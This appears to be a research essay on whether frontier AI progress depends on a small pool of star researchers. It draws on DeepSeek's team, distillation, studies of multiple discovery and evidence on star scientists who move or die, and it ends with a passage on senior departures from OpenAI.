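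Distillation lets a company reproduce a capability without learning how the inventor achieved it. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. One with 32 billion weights scored 94 percent on a mathematics benchmark and 62 percent on hard science questions, compared with 97 and 72 percent for R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might come to 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a company needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. A company that distills probably still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

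If distillation explains much of the speed, making it harder should lengthen the lag. A rough test of this began in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic had strengthened its defences and that the Chinese lag, then between three and six months, might grow to nine. But the United States was also closing loopholes that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, so even if the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase came from making distillation harder.

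### Independent discovery

When a second group reproduces a breakthrough, this shows that the first group was replaceable only if the second would have succeeded without it. The clearest cases are discoveries that several people made independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of these, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They argued that a large population always contains plenty of able people, so the timing of a discovery depends mainly on whether the knowledge it builds on already exists. Their argument is close to the large-pool view.

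In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton examined 264 discoveries that more than one scientist made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. He suspected that many more never came to light because scientists drop a project when they hear that someone else has finished it. Merton thought geniuses still mattered because each could do the work of many scientists. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and about 30 other scientists made the same discoveries between them, so each would have happened without him. By analogy, a star researcher could be worth dozens of colleagues to an employer even if the field would have the same ideas without the star.

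Critics doubt that the lists of multiple discoveries show so much. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that their entries often lump together different inventions that serve the same general purpose. Don Patinkin (1983), in *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message*, wanted to count only people who had made the idea central to their work, not those who had mentioned it in passing, which removes many supposed co-discoverers. The lists also leave out everything that only one person found.

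The psychologist Dean Simonton (1979) argued that chance could produce counts like Merton's. Suppose the number of people who discover each idea follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, with mean $\mu$. There should then be $\mu/3$ times as many triple discoveries as double ones. Merton's 51 triples and 179 doubles give $\mu\approx0.85$. With that mean, 43 percent of the available ideas go undiscovered in the period, and about 63 percent of those discovered have only one discoverer. On this account, most discoveries would have been delayed if one person had been missing, although the calculation leaves out people who gave up when they heard of someone else's discovery.

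Reasoning models come close to a multiple discovery. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. In August, researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind showed that a model given extra computation when answering could beat one 14 times larger on some problems (Snell and colleagues, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*). In the same week of January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each described a reasoning model that did not use the elaborate search methods many researchers had thought necessary. The two teams apparently worked independently, but both had seen o1. Other groups were probably months rather than years away from the basic idea. It is less clear that any of them would have used enough compute to make it work if o1 had not shown that the approach was worthwhile.

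Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases in April 2026 came too close together for either company to have copied the other's finished model. But a big jump in cyber skills doesn't require a new idea. Both companies may have reached a large enough scale of training at about the same time, as the scale view would predict.

### How long an idea would have waited

A simple model shows how much the number of independent groups matters. Suppose that $n$ equally good groups are looking for the same idea, and each would find it in $T$ years on average. If they work independently, and each is as likely to succeed in one month as in any other, the first discovery comes after $T/n$ years on average. With one group fewer, it comes after $T/(n-1)$ years. The delay is

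$$\frac{T}{n-1}-\frac{T}{n}=\frac{T}{n(n-1)} .$$

With $T=5$, losing one group delays the idea by two and a half years if there were two groups, three months if there were five, and about three weeks if there were ten.

These figures are for a group picked at random, which usually wouldn't have been first anyway. Removing the group that was first delays the discovery until the runner-up makes it, which takes another $T/(n-1)$ years on average, or 15 months with five groups and five years with two. This is the relevant figure for o1, because we know who was first. The gap between releases is a misleading measure of this delay. If nobody copied, the gap between the first and second discovery would equal the delay that the inventors' absence would have caused. Copying shortens the gap but not the delay, so a four-month gap is compatible with a delay of years.

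The model also assumes that the lost researchers stop working. If they join other groups, most of the delay may disappear. When the groups are unequal, losing the fastest one causes a longer delay. For example, if one of the five is four times as fast as each of the others, the first discovery takes seven and a half months on average, and twice as long without that group.

If each idea builds on the last, permanently losing one of $n$ groups delays every later idea, not just the next one. Each step takes $T/(n-1)$ years instead of $T/n$, so the field's pace falls by a fraction $1/n$, which is a fifth with five groups and a half with two.

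Frontier developers aren't independent, however. They read the same papers, hire one another's staff and learn from one another's releases. If the loss of one group deprives the other four of useful results and makes each 10 percent slower, the delay rises from three months to nearly five. Shared beliefs can matter more. Suppose that the five companies follow only two approaches, and that companies with the same approach succeed or fail together. Losing one company would then cause almost no delay, as long as another was following the same approach. But the delay would be two and a half years if everyone following one of the approaches were lost, even if they were only a few dozen people.

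## DeepSeek's young team and China's supply of researchers

The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with the view that progress depends on a small pool of well-known researchers. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund, founded the company in 2023. Its R1 model came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and Silicon Valley recruiters had probably never heard of most of the people who built R1.

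### Who they were

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, to look up the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers. They found the past employers and universities of 201. Of these, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, but 31 had stayed for just a year. Google, with one researcher, is the only frontier developer on the list of American institutions. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update covers seven papers and 356 people, and the share who had never left Chinese institutions was almost the same, at 53.5 percent.

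The core team was much smaller. Only 31 people appear on all five papers, and the R1 paper names 18 core contributors. The V3 report lists 197 authors, including 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance.

According to KrASIA, Liang described his staff as fresh graduates of top universities, doctoral interns in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of school. He told 36Kr in 2023 that hiring experienced people was right for a company with short-term goals, but that ability, creativity and passion mattered more over a longer period (Fortune, 2025). CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster, quotes him as saying that China undervalues its best people because it does so little "hardcore innovation" that they never get a chance to be recognised. This is also the large-pool view's argument about untested talent, and Liang staffed his company according to it.

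### How young and how experienced

Zegart and Johnston dispute the popular story that novices built DeepSeek's models. They compared the publication records of DeepSeek's authors with those of the people credited on OpenAI's o1. The h-index in the table is the largest number $h$ for which a researcher has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each.

| Group | Mean citations | Median citations | Median h-index |
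|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors with records | 1,059 | 249 | 7 |
| The 31 on all five DeepSeek papers | 1,554 | 501 | 10 |
| OpenAI's o1 authors | 4,403 | 338 | 6 |

On these figures, the typical DeepSeek author had a record similar to the typical o1 author's, but OpenAI had a few very widely cited people who raised its mean. DeepSeek's 31 core authors look stronger than OpenAI's team, but the comparison is unfair because it includes everyone on OpenAI's list.

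The records also look unreliable. Half of the 31 have more than 50 publications, which is a lot for people a few years out of university. The American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen. Many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters, so OpenAlex has probably merged some of these researchers with namesakes in medicine and other fields. Such errors would make the team seem more experienced and more international than it was.

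The citation counts also include citations of DeepSeek's own papers. The median for all authors rose from 249 to 681 in the update, partly because other researchers cited the papers DeepSeek published in 2025. Even a perfect publication record wouldn't show whether someone had ever run a large training job.

A better check is to look at who worked on a particular advance. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which is not among Zegart and Johnston's five papers, introduced DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method. Three of its four core contributors did the work as interns. It therefore seems right to call these researchers young, but only partly right to call them inexperienced, since the interns were doctoral students at leading universities who already knew how to do research.

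### Two methods and the skill they took

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. For every earlier token, each layer of a transformer needs a key, a list of numbers for judging whether that token is relevant, and a value, which carries the information to pass on. The software stores these to avoid recalculating them. DeepSeek-V2 has 60 layers, each with 128 attention heads that use keys and values of 128 numbers. In an ordinary design of that size, each token would take up $2\times128\times128=32{,}768$ numbers per layer. A text of 128,000 tokens would need about 500 gigabytes, more than six 80-gigabyte chips can hold.

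With MLA, the software instead stores one short list $c$ of 512 numbers, from which the model can rebuild every key and value in the layer:

$$k=W_K\,c,\qquad v=W_V\,c .$$

Training sets the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ so that the compression loses little. Rebuilding thousands of keys for each new token would be slow, but the model needs only the product of each key with the new token's query $q$, and

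$$q^\top k=q^\top W_K\,c=(W_K^\top q)^\top c .$$

The software can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored lists. But models usually encode word order by rotating each key by an angle that depends on its position, and the rotation prevents this shortcut. DeepSeek's team avoided this by putting position into a separate key of 64 numbers. That makes 576 numbers per token and layer instead of 32,768, which reduces the 500 gigabytes to about nine. In the abstract that Zegart and Johnston reprint, DeepSeek reported a cache 93.3 percent smaller than that of its previous large model, which already used a simpler method of saving memory.

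A good graduate student could do this algebra. It was probably harder to see that memory was what they should save, and to show by experiment that a model using so much less of it would be just as good. Liang said in a 2024 interview that the idea came from a young researcher's personal interest, and that a team then spent several months getting it to work.

The method in *DeepSeekMath* is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, developers train a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. Training then reinforces answers that beat the prediction. GRPO does without the second model. The first model answers the same question several times, and the software compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

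$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)} .$$

If four of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets $+1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

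Epoch AI calls both methods signs of great research taste. It also suggests that a shortage of compute pushes companies to try risky ideas for saving it, which would explain why DeepSeek looked for parts it could remove that used a lot of compute. But other researchers could have found GRPO too. In the same month, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere proposed a similar method in *Back to Basics* (2024), which compares each answer with the average of the others. A year later, Liu and colleagues showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that GRPO's formula encouraged long wrong answers, and corrected it by removing two divisions.

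### A large pool or a different small one

DeepSeek's interns who had never worked for a famous developer are good evidence that counts of famous researchers miss some people who can do the work. But they aren't evidence that thousands more could have done it, because DeepSeek picked a small group from the best graduates in a very large country and gave them something few other young researchers had.

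DeepSeek also had compute. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, financed the company in full, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. High-Flyer had also built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which it bought before the United States restricted their export in October 2022. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), by An, Bi and colleagues, describes the cluster. So although DeepSeek's researchers were young, some of its engineers had run a cluster that large, experience that Chinese recruiters still look for in 2026. DeepSeek's well-known figure of \$6 million for training V3 covers only the final run, and Zegart and Johnston cite estimates of the full compute cost that are closer to half a billion dollars.

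Management may have helped too. 冯 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek无人创业* that the research team has only two levels, Liang and the researchers, and that Liang will move resources to a young researcher's good idea. Nobody clocks in or works overtime. Liang thinks a person can do only six to eight hours of good work a day, and that tired people make bad decisions that waste compute.

Several Chinese companies, not just one exceptional group, evidently had the people needed to do this work at the same time. Zhipu had the best open model by June 2026, and Moonshot and Alibaba have also built strong ones. These teams weren't independent of DeepSeek, though, because they could all read its papers.

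According to 冯, four of the 31 core authors have moved to other companies. Luo Fuli now runs Xiaomi's model lab, Wang Bingxuan went to Tencent, Ruan Chong to the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, and Guo Daya to ByteDance. 冯 doesn't consider this a high loss rate and says departures have become rarer since DeepSeek raised money and gave important staff stock options. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes a less reassuring summary from the Chinese news site The Paper, which found that DeepSeek had lost core people in language models, agents, text recognition and multimodal work.

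The Hoover update reports that the core group still has 31 members, each credited on all seven papers. But the four had joined other companies by the month V4, the last model those papers cover, was released. DeepSeek must have kept crediting people after they left, so its author lists can't show that the team stayed together.

Liang told investors in 2026 that team stability was his biggest risk and a core interest he could not compromise on. That concern is consistent with his having built the team out of newcomers if, as David Luan believes, the skill is both rare and quick to learn.

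DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. It led the Chinese open models, but DeepSeek's own report put it three to six months behind the frontier, and ChinaTalk's writers thought it felt further behind. R1 had trailed by a similar amount, so DeepSeek had neither caught up nor clearly fallen back.

The departures probably don't explain the long wait for V4. Insiders told 36Kr that a training run had failed badly in mid-2025, while the company was moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's and was divided over what to train. 冯 dates all four departures to November 2025 or later, although CGTN had already reported in January 2025 that Xiaomi had hired someone away from DeepSeek. Compute was a clearer constraint. DeepSeek put off training an image-generation model partly because it lacked compute and cash, and Investor.bg's *DeepSeek представя флагманския си AI модел една година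 след първоначалния пробив* reports that it could offer only very limited access to V4 Pro because it lacked chips. DeepSeek's team stayed largely intact but couldn't pull ahead without more chips, as the scale view would predict, though a forced change of chip supplier would have slowed a rich company too.

DeepSeek has also moved away from hiring only the young. Chow (2026), in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*, reports that it recruited an engineer who had worked at a leading trading firm to help build the software that turns a model into an agent. According to Hale (2026), in *Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI*, a month later the company wanted to at least double the size of every department. By Liang's own rule, a company in a hurry should hire experienced people.

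### The supply behind the team

DeepSeek could be selective because China trains so many researchers. The Carnegie Endowment's China centre measured this in September 2026 by tracing people with papers at NeurIPS, the AI conference. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that the conference had 9,617 distinct authors in 2022, of whom Carnegie traced 3,153, and 25,677 in 2025, of whom it traced 10,280. Carnegie recorded where each person took their first degree and where they worked in the year after the conference. It used the method of an earlier project, which relied on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

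China's share of these researchers rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent in three years, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The number in the United States still grew. If the people Carnegie traced are typical of all authors, it rose from about 4,500 in 2022 to 8,800 in 2025, while the number in China rose from about 2,600 to 10,400.

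Of those now working in China, 97 percent trained there, compared with 34 percent in the United States. "Trained" refers only to the first degree, so Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, who has an American doctorate, would count as trained in China.

More Chinese graduates also stay. Among researchers with a first degree from China, 69 percent now work there, up from 57 percent in 2022. Carnegie attributes this to the growth of China's AI industry and to stricter American visa rules, and Chinese limits on some citizens' travel may now contribute too. The United States still keeps 89 percent of its own graduates and gains many more researchers from abroad than it loses.

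Few Chinese researchers who had already settled in America seem to have gone back. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on a sample of authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of 100 Chinese researchers who were then at American institutions, 87 were still in the country in 2025 and ten had returned to China, KrASIA reports. Zegart and Johnston give the opposite impression, that America trains Chinese researchers who then go home. But they looked only at people credited on a Chinese company's papers, so they were bound to miss most of those who stayed in America.

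Conference authorship is a loose proxy for the skill in dispute. NeurIPS papers cover every kind of machine learning, a minor co-author counts as much as the person who had the idea, and most authors have never trained a large model. Frontier developers also publish little about their best methods. Carnegie's sample includes too many academics and too few industry researchers, though Carnegie says this doesn't change the direction of the American and Chinese trends. Still, the top institution changed from Google in 2022 to Peking University in 2025, and American companies could lose ground in such a ranking just by publishing less.

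Other counts give very different ratios. Carnegie's figures imply about 1.2 researchers in China for each one in the United States. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) cites the data company Digital Science, which counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, or about 3.6 to one. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* reports, using the same company's data, that 47 percent of China's leading AI researchers are still students, compared with 30 percent in Western countries.

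The argument depends on what share of such people could do frontier work if a developer gave them the chance. If it is one in a hundred, the NeurIPS authors of 2025 include about 260 of them, and the small-pool view is roughly right about the size. If it is one in ten, there are about 2,600 from one year of one conference. DeepSeek's interns make the higher figure more plausible, but the company hasn't said how many interns it didn't keep.

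## Whether star performers stay as productive after a move

A company that offers a researcher \$100 million is betting that the researcher will do as well in the new job as in the old one. How much of a person's performance survives a move is called its portability, and it varies by profession. Stock analysts and surgeons lose part of their performance when they change workplaces, while professors mostly keep theirs. Groysberg (2011), in *Transferable skills?*, described a widespread belief that stars are free agents, so that an outstanding professional at Goldman Sachs could cross the street to Morgan Stanley "without missing a beat". That may be true of some workers, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* suggests restaurant chefs as an example, the trade to which 36Kr compared AI researchers.

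### People who change employer

The best-known study of whether stars stay as productive after a move is Groysberg, Lee and Nanda's *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008). It examines security analysts, who study companies and advise investors on which shares to buy, and defines stars as those ranked best in Institutional Investor magazine's annual poll of investors. Stars who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was largest for those who moved alone or joined a weaker firm. For those who moved between equally good firms, it lasted two years. Stars who moved with teammates, or to a better firm, showed no significant decline. A 2004 Harvard Business Review article by Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, based on 1,052 star analysts at 78 investment banks, put the average fall in performance at about 20 percent.

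The stars who moved to better firms may still have left some of their skill behind. If an analyst works 20 percent less effectively among unfamiliar colleagues, but the new firm's resources raise everyone's results by 25 percent, the two effects cancel, since $0.8\times1.25=1$. The result for teams is also ambiguous, because a bank that hires a whole group probably wants it badly and supports it well. Still, it gives AI developers a reason to recruit groups rather than individuals.

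A ranking also can't show whether investors got worse advice overall, because when one analyst drops a place, another moves up. The study's share price results don't isolate productivity either, because share prices reflect what a star produces minus what the star costs. The market reacted worst when a firm hired a star from a more capable competitor. In Groysberg and Nanda's 2004 version of the study, investors treated a star's departure as neither good nor bad for the firm left behind, but a firm can lose a very productive person without losing value if it was paying that person everything they were worth.

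Surgeons allow a cleaner comparison because many of them operate at several hospitals at the same time. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, followed just over 200 heart surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals through more than 38,000 bypass operations. A surgeon's results at one hospital improved significantly with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but not with the number done elsewhere. Huckman and Pisano suggest that surgeons become familiar with a particular hospital's assets (quoted in Healthcare Economist, 2009). The design can't rule out that surgeons get more patients at the hospitals where they already do best. And if recent experience is what matters, a surgeon who moves permanently can rebuild it.

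Some of that familiarity is with colleagues. *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* (Chen, 2021) used American insurance records for two heart procedures to measure how often the doctor performing the procedure had worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10 to 14 percent. Even excellent doctors may lack such experience with one another on a new team.

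Academics keep more of their productivity when they move. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) compares what each person published after a move with a projection of their earlier publication trend. Output stayed within about 5 percent of the projection, even for people who moved to more prestigious institutions. Unlike an analyst or AI researcher, a professor can usually keep the same research questions and distant co-authors, and often the same grants.

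The quality of the work held up less well. Four years after a move, citations were about 11 percent below the adjusted trend, and the share of papers among the world's most cited 1 percent had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points. The study calls these changes modest, but only one paper in a hundred reaches that top group, so a loss of 0.6 points could matter a good deal if progress depends on rare breakthroughs.

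### Moves by AI researchers

Publications are a poor measure of how joining a company affects AI researchers. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarises work by Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), who tracked 143,000 AI researchers between 2000 and 2021. The longer researchers spent in industry after leaving universities, the less cited, disruptive and novel their papers became. A paper is considered disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Yet *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists a 2024 analysis in which papers by industrial teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited.

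Both findings may be right, because one follows individuals over time and the other compares teams. Industrial teams may do better because they have more compute, while a researcher who joins one publishes less of their best work because the employer keeps it secret. Counting papers therefore doesn't distinguish a researcher who has run out of ideas from one whose ideas now go into a product.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses employment records to map moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. In the pooled sample, the tenth of companies that hired the most people from AI jobs made 73 percent of all such hires in 2022, up from 56 percent in 2010. But in the United States, only 73 percent of the most central tenth of companies stayed in that group from one year to the next, compared with 91 percent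 in the network of other workers' moves.

A company counts as central if it attracts people from other central companies. A one-standard-deviation rise in centrality was associated with a market value about 2.3 percent higher the following year, with the size of the company's AI staff held constant. After an unusually large jump in centrality, companies were worth about 10 percent more than similar ones without a jump. The evidence for higher earnings was weaker. Li and colleagues point out that a company with improving prospects may attract workers and investors at the same time, in which case the hires didn't cause the gain.

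These figures are weak evidence about a few hundred frontier researchers. Li and colleagues include anyone whose previous job description contained one of 213 AI-related terms, and they cover only listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, which excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data also end just as companies began competing for people who train large language models. The study measures a company's value after hiring, not how well the people it hired perform.

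### Colleagues who lose a star

Job moves are hard to interpret because people choose when to leave and employers choose whom to pursue. An unexpected death involves no such choice. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, and followed the medical school faculty who had written papers with them. They compared the change in these co-authors' output with the change among similar scientists whose star collaborators had lived:

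$$\text{effect}=(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{bereaved}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{comparison}} .$$

The bereaved co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent, weighting each paper by how often its journal is cited. The decline became statistically clear only after three or four years, and Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found no sign of a recovery. The stars had 47 co-authors on average, so the combined loss after each death roughly equaled the entire output of two to four of them. Their 2007 draft, which covered 137 stars, put the decline at 8 to 18 percent, so the estimate is fairly sensitive to the choice of cases.

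The co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas. Those whose research topics were closest to the star's saw a fall of 12.2 percent, while working at the same institution made no detectable difference. Co-authors of the most cited stars lost more than others, but co-authors of the best-funded stars didn't. If the stars had mattered mainly because they steered grants towards their friends, the pattern should have been the reverse. This supports the small-pool view's claim that some people make others more productive in ways that money can't replace.

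Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to study the co-inventors of about 4,700 ordinary inventors who died young. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4 percent less than comparable inventors and had 15 percent fewer citation-weighted patents. The effect came mostly from close-knit, long-standing teams, and not from talented inventors making weaker ones more productive.

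Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang expected that the deaths of "humdrum" co-authors would have much smaller effects. Jaravel and colleagues suggest otherwise, although patents and papers are different measures, and inventors depend on each other in different ways from professors. So if an AI team struggles after a colleague leaves, that doesn't show the colleague was one of a few hundred exceptional people. An ordinary colleague who had worked with the team for years might have left the same gap.

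### What happens to the field

Even if collaborators never recover, the field may. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to find 3,076 narrow subfields in which these stars had worked, and compared them with more than 31,000 subfields whose stars had survived. After a death, the star's collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while everybody else published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the net change is roughly

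$$0.11\times(-20.7)+0.89\times8.6\approx5.4 .$$

The direct estimate is a 5.2 percent rise, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change. Within five years, the newcomers had fully offset the collaborators' decline.

Most of the growth came from outsiders who had barely worked in the subfield before. They tackled its main questions, but drew on newer research and mostly didn't build on the star's work. The increase was largest among highly cited papers. Hardly any of the stars had controlled funding or journals. Only three of the 452 had recently served on a grant panel of the US National Institutes of Health, and three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders hadn't wanted to challenge someone so eminent, because most of them entered after the death of one of the most accomplished stars.

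The result counts against the idea that a field stalls when it loses a leader, but it doesn't show that biology does better without its best people. The figures leave out the stars' own papers, so a subfield's total output may have fallen even where everyone else's rose. Outsiders who entered may also have abandoned other useful work. The result also shows that studying only collaborators can mislead, because it counts the losses but leaves out the people who take over.

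### People compared with equipment, and stars who arrive

The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933, and Allied bombs later destroyed German university buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares science departments that suffered these losses to different degrees to test whether people or facilities matter more. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced it by 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but those that lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Losing stars was especially harmful, partly because the departments hired weaker scientists afterwards.

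This result strongly supports the small-pool view, but it concerns departments rather than science as a whole, and many of the dismissed scientists went on working abroad. The four-to-one ratio also depends on how much equipment the work needed. A mathematician whose office was bombed could work in another room, but frontier AI needs far more equipment, and a pretraining researcher can't do the job without chips.

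*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) examines how the same events affected the United States. It compares American patenting in the fields of chemists who fled there with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés mostly drew new people into those fields and did little to increase patenting by inventors who were already there, so their main contribution may have been to train and attract others. That fits David Luan's account of how people learn to build frontier models. But the comparison doesn't show a net gain for the world, because it leaves out what Germany lost and what the new recruits would otherwise have invented.

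Hiring a star can lower the performance of the people already there. The business school IESE describes research that found this effect among stock analysts, with larger declines when the star had higher status. The analysts lost more by giving up resources to the star than they gained by learning from the star. In an AI company, that resource would probably be compute, since other teams can't use the chips a new star receives.

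### How far the findings apply to AI developers

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from differences in whose output they count. Results about individuals and departments mostly concern how a company ranks against its competitors.

| Study | Whose output it counts | What it can't show | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groysberg and colleagues | Stars who moved | Whether investors got worse advice overall | Rank |
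| Huckman and Pisano | Surgeons at several hospitals | Results after a permanent move | Rank |
| Azoulay and colleagues (2010) | A dead star's co-authors | Whether others filled the gap | Rank, and pace if nobody fills it |
| Jaravel and colleagues | A dead inventor's co-inventors | Whether other teams made the inventions | Rank, and pace if nobody does |
| Azoulay and colleagues (2019) | Everyone else in the star's subfield | The loss of the star's own papers | Pace |
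| Waldinger | University departments | What the dismissed scientists did elsewhere | Rank |
| Moser and colleagues | American inventors in the émigrés' fields | What Germany and other fields lost | A country's rank |

Only the 2019 study tests the pace claim fairly directly, and Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying it to other kinds of science, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment forces researchers into a few large teams. Frontier AI is much more like particle physics than biology in this respect. An outsider could read a dead biologist's papers and apply for a grant, but nobody outside a frontier developer can see its current training recipe or start a competing pretraining run. Azoulay and colleagues also found signs, though not statistically firm ones, that fewer outsiders enter tight-knit fields that share a narrow set of methods. Frontier developers are similarly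 tight-knit and share a narrow set of methods.

The employer's ownership of compute has the opposite effect. When a research lead quits, the chips stay, and managers can reassign them the next day. An insider with a rival idea may then get to test it. So replacements should come from inside the company more quickly than they do in biology, provided the company has trained anyone who could use the chips well.

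AI researchers can bring knowledge of a rival's failed experiments, unlike analysts and surgeons, so studies of analysts and surgeons who moved may understate what a new AI hire is worth in the first months. This advantage fades as the new colleagues learn what the hire knows and the old employer's methods go out of date. After that, the hire has to be productive in an unfamiliar organisation with its own code, tools and data. The analysts struggled to be productive in unfamiliar organisations.

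A rough calculation shows that a star's move can affect a company's rank much more than the field's pace. Suppose that each of five developers has 20 ordinary researchers and one star who produces as much as five of them, so each company's output is 25 and the field's is 125. One star leaves for another of the five, and the 20 colleagues left behind become 8 percent less productive, the upper figure from *Superstar Extinction*. Their company's output falls by 26 percent, to 18.4. If the star is 20 percent less productive at the new company, as the analysts were, but the new colleagues gain as much output as the old ones lost, the field loses only 1 unit out of 125, or 0.8 percent. If the new colleagues gain nothing, it loses 2.1 percent. If the star retires instead and nobody fills the gap, the field loses 5.3 percent.

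## What happened when senior researchers left OpenAI, xAI and Google

If losing a star researcher cuts a company's research output by a quarter, as simple assumptions suggest, the effect should be visible in the company's later models. Three frontier developers have lost enough senior people to check this. OpenAI has lost most of its early research leaders, xAI has lost every founder except Elon Musk, and Google DeepMind lost two of its most famous researchers in the same week of June 2026.

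Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI recalculates the scores as new results arrive, so comparisons are safest within a single version. In the 1 September 2026 version, the best models improved by 6 points a year before the first reasoning model came out in September 2024, and have improved by 14 points a year since.

### OpenAI's output and its lead

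The group that founded Anthropic in 2021 included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and several of the people behind GPT-3. OpenAI took 15 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, then almost three years to get to GPT-4. The departures may have contributed to the longer gap, as the small-pool view predicts, but GPT-4 was also a much bigger project, OpenAI finished training it about seven months before releasing it, and the company released ChatGPT in the meantime. This version of the index starts in 2023, so it can't show whether the departures slowed OpenAI down.

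Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder who had helped lead post-training, went to Anthropic in August. On 25 September, technology chief Mira Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, who ran post-training research, announced that they were leaving.

OpenAI had released o1-preview 13 days before that announcement, and the people who left had been in charge while the company developed it. They probably deserve some credit for o3 too, which OpenAI announced in December. If their influence lasted about a year, GPT-5, from August 2025, is a borderline case, and the later models better show how OpenAI did without them. OpenAI's main models improved by 11.5 points a year between o1 and GPT-5, and by 12 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026.

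The second period also follows the summer of 2025, when at least ten OpenAI researchers moved to Meta. OpenAI's best score rose by only 0.3 points in the four months after GPT-5. But GPT-5.2 ended this stall in December, and four months between big releases is not unusual.

OpenAI promoted Jakub Pachocki, who had been the overall lead on GPT-4, to succeed Sutskever as chief scientist. This counts against the idea that nobody could replace the people who left, though a supporter of the small-pool view can reply that OpenAI employed more of the few hundred than most companies and could spare some. Some of the people who left also came back. Axios mentions that some of Meta's recruits soon left for OpenAI, and that Lilian Weng, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines, was reportedly returning to work on AI that improves AI. Zoph returned too, but Kahn (2026), in *Defections from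 Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, reports that he ran enterprise sales and has since left again, so his return is not evidence about research.

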